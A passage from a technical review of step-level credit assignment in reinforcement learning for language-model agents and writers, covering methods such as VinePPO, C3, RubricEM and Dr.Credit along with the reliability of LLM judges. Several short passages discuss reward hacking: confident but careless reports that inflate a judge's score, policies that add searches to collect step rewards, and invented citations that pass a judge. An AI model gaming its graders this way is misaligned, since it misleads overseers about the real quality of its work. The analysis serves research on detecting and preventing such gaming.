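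In a pilot study with ten people and eight books, changing only the style raised readers' satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51, while adding detail and developing scenes raised it to 4.27. This suggests that personal taste involves more than style, though the sample is tiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the Goodreads reviews into reader profiles and wrote the rewrites. The reward model's training rankings record how well each rewrite fits a profile. The Goodreads members never compared the rewrites themselves, so the reward may reflect a language model's stereotype of someone who likes gothic novels rather than what such readers prefer.

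*PREFINE* (2025) builds a simulated critic from one user's past story ratings and has it suggest improvements to a draft. This avoids training a separate reward model for each user, but the suggestions can still be wrong for the user if the simulation is inaccurate. Rewards based on a user's own replies, discussed in a later section, would avoid the simulation but provide much less data.

A developer could use both a shared reward and a separate one for the intended reader or group. Hardly any reader wants gibberish, contradictions or a broken word limit, so the shared reward can penalise these using everyone's data. Preferences about tone, pacing or difficulty are better left to the separate reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes one way to build such a reward from few judgements. A language model uses one expert's scores and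 comments on stories to write a rubric that helps a weaker judge imitate the expert. The model is told to match the expert's advantages instead of the absolute scores, since any constant difference between the judge's scores and the expert's cancels out when advantages are calculated.

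## Dividing a final score among the steps

Dividing credit among an agent's searches, tool calls and messages raises the same problem as dividing it between the clue and the twist in a mystery, and giving every step the same credit often rewards or penalises the wrong ones. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, classified the steps of early ALFWorld training by whether they brought the agent closer to its goal. GRPO penalised the steps in failed rollouts that did, about 22.0% of the total there, and rewarded the steps in successful rollouts that did not, about 65.3%. Their method credits a step for shortening the path to a known goal, and it depends on different rollouts passing through identical states. This makes it hard to apply to stories, which have no goal state and whose drafts almost never share the same text for long.

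More general methods start from the value of a state, $V(s)$, which is the average final score the policy would get if it carried on from there. If the state is simply the text so far and all the reward comes at the end, the advantage of a step is the change in value:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If a research agent's expected final score is 0.50 before a search and 0.60 after it, the search should receive a credit of +0.10. Nobody knows the true expected scores, so each method has to estimate them or find a substitute.

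### Predicting values and sampling them

PPO's critic learns to predict these values from past scores. It needs no correct answers, so it can learn from a soft reward, but it also learns the judge's biases. The bigger problem is that critics predict poorly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's predictions with near-true values, obtained by finishing each partial solution to a mathematics problem 256 times. For most of training, the critic was about as accurate as random guessing at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew as the reasoning went on, perhaps because later steps look less like the training data.

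VinePPO drops the critic and samples. From each intermediate state it generates $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_k$, scores them, and takes the average:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

With nine continuations per state, each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and in two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Its individual estimates are rough. If the policy succeeds half the time, the average of nine pass-or-fail results has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.24. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than that, so the method relies on errors cancelling over many rollouts.

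The formula doesn't require a known answer, although Kazemnejad and colleagues used one to score the continuations. With a soft reward, a judge has to grade every continuation. A story with ten scenes needs about 90 continuations and 90 gradings per draft. A software agent with 64 turns needs 576 of each, plus a working copy of the environment for every continuation.

### Swapping one message and running the rest

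Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use sampling to credit messages within a team of language-model agents. Their method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples $n$ alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average final score after alternative $j$, its advantage is measured against the other alternatives, leaving out $j$ itself:

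$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k.$$

If four alternative plans lead to average scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the first gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, where 0.5 is the mean of the other three.

To check these credits, Chen and colleagues ranked the alternatives again using 16 new continuations each. C3's ranking, which used four continuations, correlated at 0.69 with this reference ranking, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same rollouts. Two independent reference rankings correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 could not have scored much higher.

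These results come from a two-agent team. When the researchers split C3's continuations into two halves and compared the rankings, the correlation for the first message was 0.64 in the two-agent team and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The chain's correlation was low mainly because its first message hardly affected the answer, which left almost nothing to rank, though the noise was also larger. The researchers model this correlation as $S/(S+2N)$, where $S$ is the variance of the alternatives' true values and $N$ is the noise variance of a four-continuation average. For the two-agent team, $S$ was 0.077 and $N$ was 0.023. If a soft judge doubled the noise, the predicted correlation would fall from 0.63 to about 0.46.

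Chen and colleagues tested C3 only on tasks with checkable answers. The method doesn't require them, but its credits are exact only "for the terminal reward it is given", so if a judge supplies that reward, the judge's bias carries over into the credits.

An option that takes less compute is to delete an agent's contribution and see how the result changes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, did this with pairs of agents solving mathematics problems, and the gains varied across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues object that deletion measures the value of having the agent there, whereas training requires the value of the particular message. Deletion also gives the downstream agents an input they would never normally see, which shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount. Extra rollouts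 don't remove this shift.

### Using the ending, or the answer, to judge the steps

Hindsight methods avoid new rollouts. Once an attempt has succeeded, they compare how likely an action is given that success with how likely it was beforehand:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{successful ending})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A ratio above 1 suggests that the action helped. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that $h$ is difficult to estimate. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by adding the successful ending to the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then gives to each action. The paper's method, HCAPO, multiplies the final reward by the ratio, normalises the result, and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

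Compared with GRPO, HCAPO raised success from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so hindsight adds little to this simpler form of step credit. HCAPO's estimate of the ratio also has a weakness, because it divides by the average hindsight probability over the whole rollout instead of by $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. An obvious action, such as opening the only door, has a high probability with or without hindsight, so its true ratio is about 1. HCAPO's estimate will be higher if the other actions were less predictable.

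The method also requires knowing that the attempt succeeded. A report graded 0.7 has no clear successful ending to put in the prompt. If a judge passes a report with an invented citation, the method will probably favour the steps that led to that citation.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, give the critic a different kind of extra information. Their agent writes a Python function after asking a simulated colleague about missing details. The critic has the reference solution $c$, which the agent never gets. For a reply of $L$ tokens $a^1,\dots,a^L$ after a conversation $o_t$, the critic's advantage is

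$$A_\theta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o_t, a^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid o_t, a^{<l}, c)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model trained on pairs of better and worse rollouts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before that training. The critic then ranks 16 candidate replies at each turn, and the agent learns to favour the higher-ranked ones.

The agent trained with SWEET-RL solved 40.4% of the programming tasks, compared with 34.4% for one trained directly on better and worse rollouts, without a critic. SWEET-RL's score fell to 31.2% without the reference solution, which is hidden from the agent, so this information was essential to the improvement. An ordinary LLM judge that also had the reference solution was less helpful for choosing between replies, because length and formatting skewed its judgments.

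Zhou and colleagues also had the agent design web pages and scored them by their similarity to a reference page. This task looks more like creative work, but the scoring still treats one design as correct. A critic trained with a reference story would learn to penalise good stories that differ from it.

### Step credit from models of preference

Two other methods need no reference solution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the policy. Their method, iStar, rewards each step according to how much more probable the second model finds it than the previous version of the policy did:

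$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \text{history})}.$$

The scale $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. The second model learns from pairs of rollouts using the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, where each rollout's score is the sum of its step rewards. The training signal is only which rollout was better, so a judge can supply it.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on SOTOPIA, in which two characters with private goals hold a conversation and GPT-4o grades how far each goal was met. In hard scenarios, iStar scored 8.06 and 7.16 on a ten-point scale, against 7.92 and 6.68 for the best standard methods. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%. The test is still useful evidence because hardly any other test of step credit uses a judged reward, but no people rated the conversations.

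Comparisons between rollouts constrain only the total reward for each rollout. Moving 0.3 of reward from one step to another in the same rollout leaves the loss on that pair of rollouts unchanged, so how the model divides the total depends on patterns across many rollouts and on its earlier training. If good negotiators in the data tend to open with a compliment, the model may give the compliment credit whether or not it helps.

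Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use an existing reward model and train nothing extra. They score the response $y$ to prompt $x$ after every token and credit each token with the change:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" gets most of the credit. On question answering, RED beat ordinary PPO on the reward model's scores and in evaluation by GPT-4. Another method, which divided the score by the reward model's attention weights, did worse than ordinary PPO, which suggests that dividing the score badly can be worse than not dividing it. RED's weakness is that reward models train on finished responses, so they may score unfinished ones unreliably.

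### Credit for getting closer to the answer

An agent that gathers information can also earn credit for learning something. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play 20 Questions, in which the player has to guess a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, they measure the probability $b_t$ that the model itself gives to the correct word. Their method, Delta-Belief-RL, credits the question with

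$$\Delta_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}.$$

A question that raises the probability from 2% to 8% receives a credit of 1.39, and one that then raises it from 8% to 9% receives 0.12. A model with 4 billion parameters reached a success rate of 33.7%, compared with 24.4% for GRPO with one score per game. IGPO is based on a similar idea, and Zhang describes it as using information gain as credit.

The method needs the correct answer during training, and a request for career advice doesn't have one. But Auzina and colleagues found that the improvement carried over to customer service and personalisation tasks that the model hadn't trained on. A developer might therefore use games with known answers to teach an assistant to ask good questions, which would avoid dividing a subjective score among those questions.

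| Method | What it needs besides the final score | Known answer or success? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | Many past rollouts | No |
| VinePPO, C3 | A state it can restore, and new continuations | No, but tested only with one |
| HCAPO | A description of the successful ending | Yes |
| SWEET-RL | A reference solution | Yes |
| iStar | Pairs of better and worse rollouts | No |
| RED | A reward model that can score partial text | No |
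| Delta-Belief-RL | The policy's own probabilities | Yes |

### Errors in the score survive the division

RED's step credits add up in a revealing way. Each partial score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and last:

$$\sum_t r_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing).$$

Here $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the score of the prompt alone. The same is true of any method that credits each step with the change in estimated value and uses the final score as the last value. If the judge's final score is too high by $e$ and the starting estimate is right, the step credits are too high by $e$ in total, however the method divides them.

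Suppose a research agent searches, reads and writes a report. The report's true expected quality is 0.50 at the start, 0.60 after the search and 0.65 after the reading. The agent then writes carelessly, and the finished report's true quality is 0.60. But the report sounds confident, and the judge gives it 0.80.

| | Search | Read | Write | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
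| Equal shares | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Accurate values before the end | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Judge scores the partial work 0.70, then 0.75 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.30 |

Each division overstates the total by 0.20, and each rewards the careless writing. They differ only in which steps receive the error.

An error can cancel if it also affects the starting estimate. If the policy always writes confidently and the judge therefore overrates every continuation by 0.20, a method that samples continuations from the start will give a starting estimate of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The credits will then be correct, as they are when a group baseline removes a constant error. Only the part of the error that the agent's own choices caused will remain.

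More precise credit could even make reward hacking faster. In the row with accurate values, the step that misled the judge receives the whole error, while equal shares spread it across all the steps. A method that accurately finds what raised the score will find tricks as readily as real improvements. None of the studies above measured this effect, but it is a reason to strengthen the judge before refining how the score is divided. Removing the error requires separate evidence about a step, such as a program's confirmation that a citation exists. The next section covers rubrics that credit the evidence and stages of research.

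### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often add step rewards to the final reward instead of dividing it. This is risky because the policy may then pursue the extra rewards for their own sake. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids the problem. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, called its potential, and sets it to zero once the rollout is finished. Each step then earns

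$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potentials cancel as RED's partial scores do:

$$\sum_t F_t = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All rollouts of a prompt begin in the same state, so the extra rewards change their totals by the same amount. A policy that was best without the extra rewards is therefore still best with them, even if the potential measures progress very poorly. A bad potential can, however, slow learning.

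Li, Li and colleagues point out that RED is a case of potential-based shaping, with the reward model's score of the partial response as the potential. The shaping is therefore guaranteed to preserve the best policy according to the reward model, even if that policy produces confident nonsense.

The guarantee also assumes that training credits each step with all the reward that follows it. From step $t$ onwards, the final reward and the shaping rewards add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. In the earlier mystery, the score fell from 5 to 4 with the clue, then rose to 8 with the twist. The clue's immediate effect is −1, but its credit is 8 − 5 = +3 when later rewards are included.

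Ordinary step rewards from a judge add up instead of canceling. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 for every search that looks useful. A report scored 0.8 after two searches gets 1.0 in total, while a report scored 0.6 after ten searches gets 1.6, so the policy learns to search more and write worse reports. The developer could instead ask the judge to grade how promising the whole project looks after each search, use that grade as the potential, and reward only the changes in it. Extra searches would then add nothing to the total. A later section covers a design that replaces the final outcome with an overseer's approval of each step.

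Several of these methods give up the guarantee. iStar subtracts the average step reward across the group, so the effect on a rollout's total depends on how many steps it has. Delta-Belief-RL ignores negative changes in belief, so if the probability of the right word goes from 20% to 40%, back to 20% and up to 40% again, the agent earns the reward for the same increase twice. Auzina and colleagues penalise extra turns, which limits the benefit of such loops, and they found training was most stable when they ignored the negative changes. The guarantee is evidently unnecessary for good results, at least where a checkable final answer also guides the policy.

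### Valuing a chain by its worst step

Adding up step rewards also lets good steps hide a bad one. Zhang describes a method called PURE, which values a state by the lowest reward still to come instead of the sum:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\big].$$

Summing step scores can rank an argument with a broken step above one without. An argument whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 2.8, while one whose three steps score 0.7 each totals 2.1. Scoring each argument by its worst step reverses the ranking, with 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. A policy rewarded by the sum can also raise its score by adding safe, pointless steps, which never raise the minimum.

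This suits mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof, and parts of a research report, where one misread source can invalidate the conclusion. It suits fiction much less, because readers forgive a dull chapter in a good novel.

PURE can work without a known answer if a judge can score the steps, but it relies on the lowest score, which judge noise affects more than an average. If all steps are equally good and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 10 scores will be about 0.15 below the true value on average, and the lowest of 50 will be about 0.22 below. Long rollouts would therefore lose value just for being long, and a single unfairly low score could determine the credit for every step before it.

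### When the data can reveal a step's effect

Even a perfectly accurate final score may not be enough to determine what a step contributed. Zhang gives two results on when it is enough.

Suppose a developer can restore the exact situation before a step, then run the agent's action and an alternative separately. If both runs continue under the same policy, judge and sources of randomness, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect in that set-up. A clever search has little effect if the policy that continues from it ignores the results, and if the judge is biased, the estimate measures the effect on that judge's score.

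The second result is an example in which logs of text, action and reward aren't enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a website shows each visitor layout A or layout B at random. The agent reacts to the layout, but the log doesn't record which one it saw. It always uses the search box with layout A and the menu with layout B, and it always succeeds. The last two columns show two possible worlds, which differ only in what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite.

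| Layout | Action | Result | Opposite action, world 1 | Opposite action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search | Success | Failure | Success |
| B | Menu | Success | Success | Failure |

In world 1, searching instead of using the menu turns failure into success with layout A and makes no difference with layout B, so its average effect is +½. In world 2, searching makes no difference with layout A and turns success into failure with layout B, so its average effect is −½. The logs are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the worlds apart.

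The problem arises because something outside the log influenced the agent's choice. Zhang notes that comparisons from logs are valid if, given the recorded state, the agent's choice is unrelated to how each action would turn out, and if every action compared has some chance of occurring. A language model that samples its actions from a fully recorded prompt can meet these conditions, which is why ordinary policy gradients work on average. But comparing actions at one particular step requires many rollouts with the same history, and in open-ended conversation there is usually only one.

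### Users and live websites can't go back

Chen and colleagues classify systems by what a restart restores. If the log contains everything that affects the rest of the run, restoring it is enough to keep the estimates unbiased. If some part is random and the system can redraw it from the right distribution, the estimates are noisier but still unbiased. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, the estimates may be biased.

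A story usually meets the strictest standard because the prompt and the text so far contain everything that affects the next chapter. Creative writing is therefore among the easiest kinds of work to resample, though it is also among the hardest to score. Zhang warns that feeding the text back into the model may still not reproduce its internal state exactly, so developers should repeat identical restarts to measure the noise.

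Live websites often fall in the last group. Pages change, requests fail, and sites may show different versions to different visitors. The server also keeps information that the agent never receives. Some actions change the site, so an agent that books the last seat on a flight can't repeat the booking on a second attempt. A research agent can avoid many of these problems by working from saved copies of pages, though it then can't follow links to pages that nobody saved.

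Restoring a user to an earlier state is harder still. Someone who has read a blunt reply will remember it, and if asked to react to nine alternatives, they would grow increasingly annoyed, which would affect their reactions. The log mostly omits their mood, their other conversations and what they did after closing the app. Delay makes the problem worse, because a developer who learns in March that advice given in January failed can't recreate the user's situation at the time. A later section covers models that spread such late results over earlier steps.

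Simulated users can be reset, and both SWEET-RL and Delta-Belief-RL train with them. The resulting credits measure what works on the simulator. Success rates held up when Auzina and colleagues replaced the answerer in 20 Questions with stronger models, but answering yes or no about a secret word leaves little room for personality. Training with a simulated user who never gets bored or offended would not teach an assistant to avoid asking too many clarifying questions.

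## Step-by-step credit for research agents

Restarting a research agent after every search is slow, and a live website may not behave the same way twice, so developers mostly score the steps directly. The agent gets a question such as "Have lower city speed limits reduced road deaths?", makes a plan, searches the web, opens pages and writes a long report with citations. Two good reports can use different sources and stress different points, so there is no reference answer to compare them with.

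Suppose rollout A finds a careful study of cities with and without lower limits, but misreads it and reports the opposite result. Rollout B runs the same search three times, opens a press release and writes a clear report that happens to be right. A judge gives A's report 0.4 and B's 0.7. If these two rollouts form the group, GRPO gives all of A's steps an advantage of −1 and all of B's +1. Training then discourages the search that found the careful study and encourages B's repeated searches.

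### A score for each stage

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides each rollout into four stages. In the Plan stage, the agent works out what the question requires and writes criteria for its own use. In Research, it searches, reads and revises the plan. In Review, it checks the evidence against its criteria and outlines the report. In Answer, it writes the report. Before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter agent learns this format by imitating examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

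The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 3 Flash, compares the eight rollouts for a question and writes separate criteria for each stage. This extends DR Tulu's evolving rubrics from the answer to the whole process. The judge then gives stage $k$ of rollout $i$ a score $R_{i,k}$ between 0 and 1. The judge is instructed not to reward an agent just for following its own plan when that plan is weak.

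A good plan should also get credit for the work it makes possible. RubricEM therefore gives each stage a return, which adds weighted scores from later stages to the stage's own score:

$$G_{i,k} = \sum_{j \ge k} \lambda_{k,j}\,R_{i,j}.$$

Li and colleagues chose these weights $\lambda_{k,j}$:

| Return for | Plan score | Research score | Review score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
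| Research | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Review | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

RubricEM then normalises the returns within each stage, so that it compares plans with plans and answers with answers:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{G_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(G_{1,k},\dots,G_{n,k})}{\mathrm{std}(G_{1,k},\dots,G_{n,k})}.$$

Without this step, the stages' returns would be on different scales, because a Plan return can reach 2.8 and an Answer return only 1. Here is the calculation for the two rollouts about speed limits, with invented scores for the first three stages.

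| | Plan | Research | Review | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B's scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A's returns | 1.80 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| B's returns | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| A's advantages | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Training now encourages A's plan and research while still discouraging its report. The two reviews scored the same, but A's review gets a negative advantage because a worse report followed it.

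The weights also change the agent's objective. In the Plan return, a gain of 0.10 in the plan's own score makes up for a loss of 0.125 in the report's score. The agent can therefore get a higher return from plans that the judge scores well but that lead to slightly worse reports. Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, would prevent this because its added rewards cancel out, whereas RubricEM's stage scores add to the total. However, the number of stages is fixed, so the agent can't collect more reward by adding steps.

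Credit within a stage is still uniform. The Research stage may contain up to ten tool calls, and all of them share one advantage, so a useless search in a good Research stage still gets a reward.

A judge that reads the whole rollout might also mark a plan down because it has seen the bad report that followed. To test this, Li and colleagues had the judge rescore 265 rollouts with the report hidden. It gave the same mark as before on 89.9% of 2,045 criteria for the first three stages. The stage scores evidently don't just copy the report's score, although the judge could have made the same mistakes both times.

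### When stage scores beat the final score

An appendix to *RubricEM* proves a condition under which stage credit is better than giving the final score to every stage. Let $\Gamma_k$ be the sum of the log-probability gradients for the tokens of stage $k$. Suppose each stage $j$ has a true score $Y_j$, which the judge's score $R_j$ estimates. With perfect scores, the average update for stage $k$ would be

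$$g_k^\star = \sum_{j\ge k}\lambda_{k,j}\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k Y_j].$$

Stage credit replaces each $Y_j$ with $R_j$. Broadcasting the final score uses $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k R_K]$ instead, where $K$ is the Answer stage. Two quantities decide which is closer to $g_k^\star$. The first, $\epsilon_{k,j}$, is the most that the judge's errors on stage $j$ can shift the average update for stage $k$. The second, $M_k$, is the distance between $g_k^\star$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k Y_K]$, and it measures what the final score would miss even with a perfect judge. The theorem states that stage credit is closer to $g_k^\star$ if

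$$\sum_{j\ge k}\lambda_{k,j}\,\epsilon_{k,j} < M_k - \epsilon_{k,K}.$$

The weights for the Research stage add up to 2.2. If every $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the judge's errors contribute at most 0.11 to stage credit and 0.05 to broadcasting, so the condition holds when $M_k$ is above 0.16.

The proof's main assumptions are that true stage scores exist and that the judge's errors have a limited effect on the update. It also requires that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with its weights and that the environment's behaviour does not depend on those weights. The proof covers the raw returns, before the normalisation that RubricEM applies in practice.

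The theorem is weaker than it looks because the target $g_k^\star$ uses the same hand-chosen weights as the method. If the developer cares only about the true quality of the report, the right average update is $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k Y_K]$, and broadcasting differs from it by at most $\epsilon_{k,K}$. Stage credit is within $\sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\epsilon_{k,j}$ of $g_k^\star$, which is itself $M_k$ away from the right update, so its error is at least $M_k - \sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\epsilon_{k,j}$. Whenever the theorem's condition holds, this error is larger than broadcasting's, even though stage credit is closer to the weighted target.

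Stage credit could still produce better reports by reducing noise in the updates. The theorem compares only average updates, and with eight rollouts per question the actual update can be far from the average. Experiments are needed to tell whether the reduction in noise outweighs the shifted target.

Li and colleagues compared four training recipes over 600 steps, using the same starting model, judge and search tools. The baseline followed DR Tulu's approach, which applies evolving criteria only to the answer. The second recipe added stage credit, and the third added reflection training instead. In reflection training, the model writes lessons from finished attempts, earns a reward based on how useful a judge finds them, and receives some of them as guidance in later attempts. The fourth recipe combined both additions. Each addition alone raised the average score across four long-answer benchmarks,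 and the combination raised it most.

Each recipe had one training run, which took about eight days on 16 GPUs, and the comparison used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over all 400 questions has a standard error of about 1 point. Using the same questions for every recipe makes the comparison more precise, but doesn't remove chance differences between training runs.

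The full recipe raised the average from 49.2 before reinforcement learning to 55.5 after 1,400 steps. That gain combines the effects of stage credit, reflection and ordinary training with the report's score as the reward. The improvement was 10.3 points on HealthBench but only 2.7 on ResearchQA.

The best evidence that the agent became better at research is its improvement on short questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, yet the average on four short-answer tests rose from 67.8 to 73.5. Most of the increase came from DeepSearchQA, a test that requires extensive searching, where the score rose from 37.0 to 53.0. A policy that had only learned to score well with a report judge would probably not improve this much on short-answer tests. But the result is for the full recipe, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stage credit.

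### Credit for new evidence

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, assign credit to individual searches and page visits. They use the rubric for the finished report to judge the evidence as it comes in. For every criterion, the method keeps a history of the support that the rollout has already found. When the agent opens a page, a judge decides how much the page adds to that history. The credit $g_{t,k}$ for criterion $k$ at turn $t$ is 0 if the page adds nothing, 0.2 if it adds partial support and 0.5 if it adds valuable new evidence. The credit for the turn is the sum over criteria, with a maximum of 1:

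$$c_t = \min\Big(1, \sum_k g_{t,k}\Big).$$

The judge then adds the new points to the history, so a later page that repeats them earns nothing.

A search returns links rather than a page to assess. If the agent later opens one of those links, the search gets the same credit as that visit. A search can also earn 0.1 for each criterion supported by the short preview of a result the agent never opens. Its total credit, too, can't exceed 1.

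The method normalises these credits over all research turns in the group, including those with no credit, and adds them to GRPO's outcome advantage $A_i^O$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^O + \frac{c_{i,t}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits. The final turn, in which the agent writes the report, gets only $A_i^O$.

Suppose the rubric for the speed-limit question has three criteria: a comparison of deaths between cities (criterion 1), data on how fast people drove (criterion 2) and a discussion of enforcement (criterion 3). The agent searches and gets links to a study and a news article about it. It opens the study, which has strong evidence on deaths and some on speeds. It then opens the article, which repeats the study's results and adds a brief remark about enforcement. For the last two columns, assume the credits in the group have a mean of 0.4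 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a poor report gives the rollout an outcome advantage of −1.

| Turn | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Credit | Normalised credit | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | – | – | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Open the study | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Open the article | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The search gets a positive advantage even though the report was poor. Without the history, the article would earn 0.9, more than the study it was based on.

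Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for 200 steps on 7,149 questions. They trained another with GRPO, using the same starting model, data and reward for the report. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks.

| Credit for research turns | Average |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 58.2 |
| Outcome and page visits | 59.7 |
| Also searches that led to visited pages | 60.4 |
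| Also previews of unvisited results (full method) | 61.7 |
| Full method, with later credit passed back to all earlier turns | 59.9 |

The full method scored 3.5 points higher than GRPO, both overall and on the three benchmarks used to test the effect of the evidence history. Removing that history lowered the score on those three by 3.0 points, so step credit without it added only about half a point. Removing the outcome advantage from the research turns but keeping it for the report lowered the score by 2.3 points, so evidence credit alone is not a good enough guide to which research will lead to a good report.

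In the last row of the table, each research turn received a share of the credit from all later turns, reduced by 5% per turn, and scores fell on all four benchmarks. This is surprising because reinforcement learning normally passes later rewards back to earlier actions. A likely reason is that most earlier turns had nothing to do with a particular discovery. A link from a search to a page identifies the turn that contributed to it.

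Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. On ResearchRubrics, which has 101 questions, crediting the searches that led to visited pages lowered the score by 1.4 points, and adding previews then raised it by 3.1.

The trained agent also needed fewer steps. With a limit of eight research turns, its reports scored 67.7 on held-out questions from the training collection, while GRPO's best score was 66.4 with twelve turns. Training took 64 hours instead of 75 because the shorter rollouts saved more time than judging added. However, the judge ran on separate machines and had about 29 extra tasks per rollout.

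### What the graders can and can't detect

Language models graded every report in both evaluations, mostly with rubrics. Dr.Credit's three outside benchmarks and at least two of RubricEM's four used a different grader from the one in training, which protects against tricks that fool only one model. Zhu and colleagues name no separate grader for their held-out questions, so the training judge may have graded those too. Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one grading model on essays, dialogues and other texts. Three LLM judges repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected total of about 121.

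*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that 63.5% of judges' errors on research reports came from using features unrelated to the core rubric. It also found that scoring reports one at a time, as RubricEM and Dr.Credit do in training, led to many ties and reversed rankings between reports of clearly different quality.

Other results are more encouraging. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experienced financial analysts and three language models marked 4,052 rubric items on financial reports. The models agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time, and the analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing automated research reports agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, also more often than the experts agreed with each other, but the test had only ten pairs of reports.

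Judges are probably more reliable at noticing that a report mentions a study than at deciding whether it interprets the study correctly, which may explain the difference. According to *LitReview Arena* (2026), a judge's scores for literature coverage correlated at 0.55 with experts' scores. But the judge had trouble telling good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements, and it strongly preferred AI drafts to the human drafts that experts ranked first.

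This matters for Dr.Credit because its step credit measures whether a page supports a criterion, and an inaccurate page can do that as well as an accurate one. The history could also discourage checking, because a second, independent study that confirms the first may add no new support and earn 0, which becomes negative after normalisation. An important finding that the rubric's writer didn't expect gets no credit either. The reward for the report includes a check that the cited pages support its claims, but not that the pages are accurate.

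Even so, Dr.Credit's advantage over GRPO on the held-out questions was larger on logical criteria (6.0 points) than on factual ones (1.5 points). Better evidence may have led to better arguments, or the reports may have had more of the features that model graders score highly. Experts could help distinguish these explanations by checking the claims and reasoning in reports from both agents, without knowing which agent wrote each one.

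### Fixed rules instead of a judge

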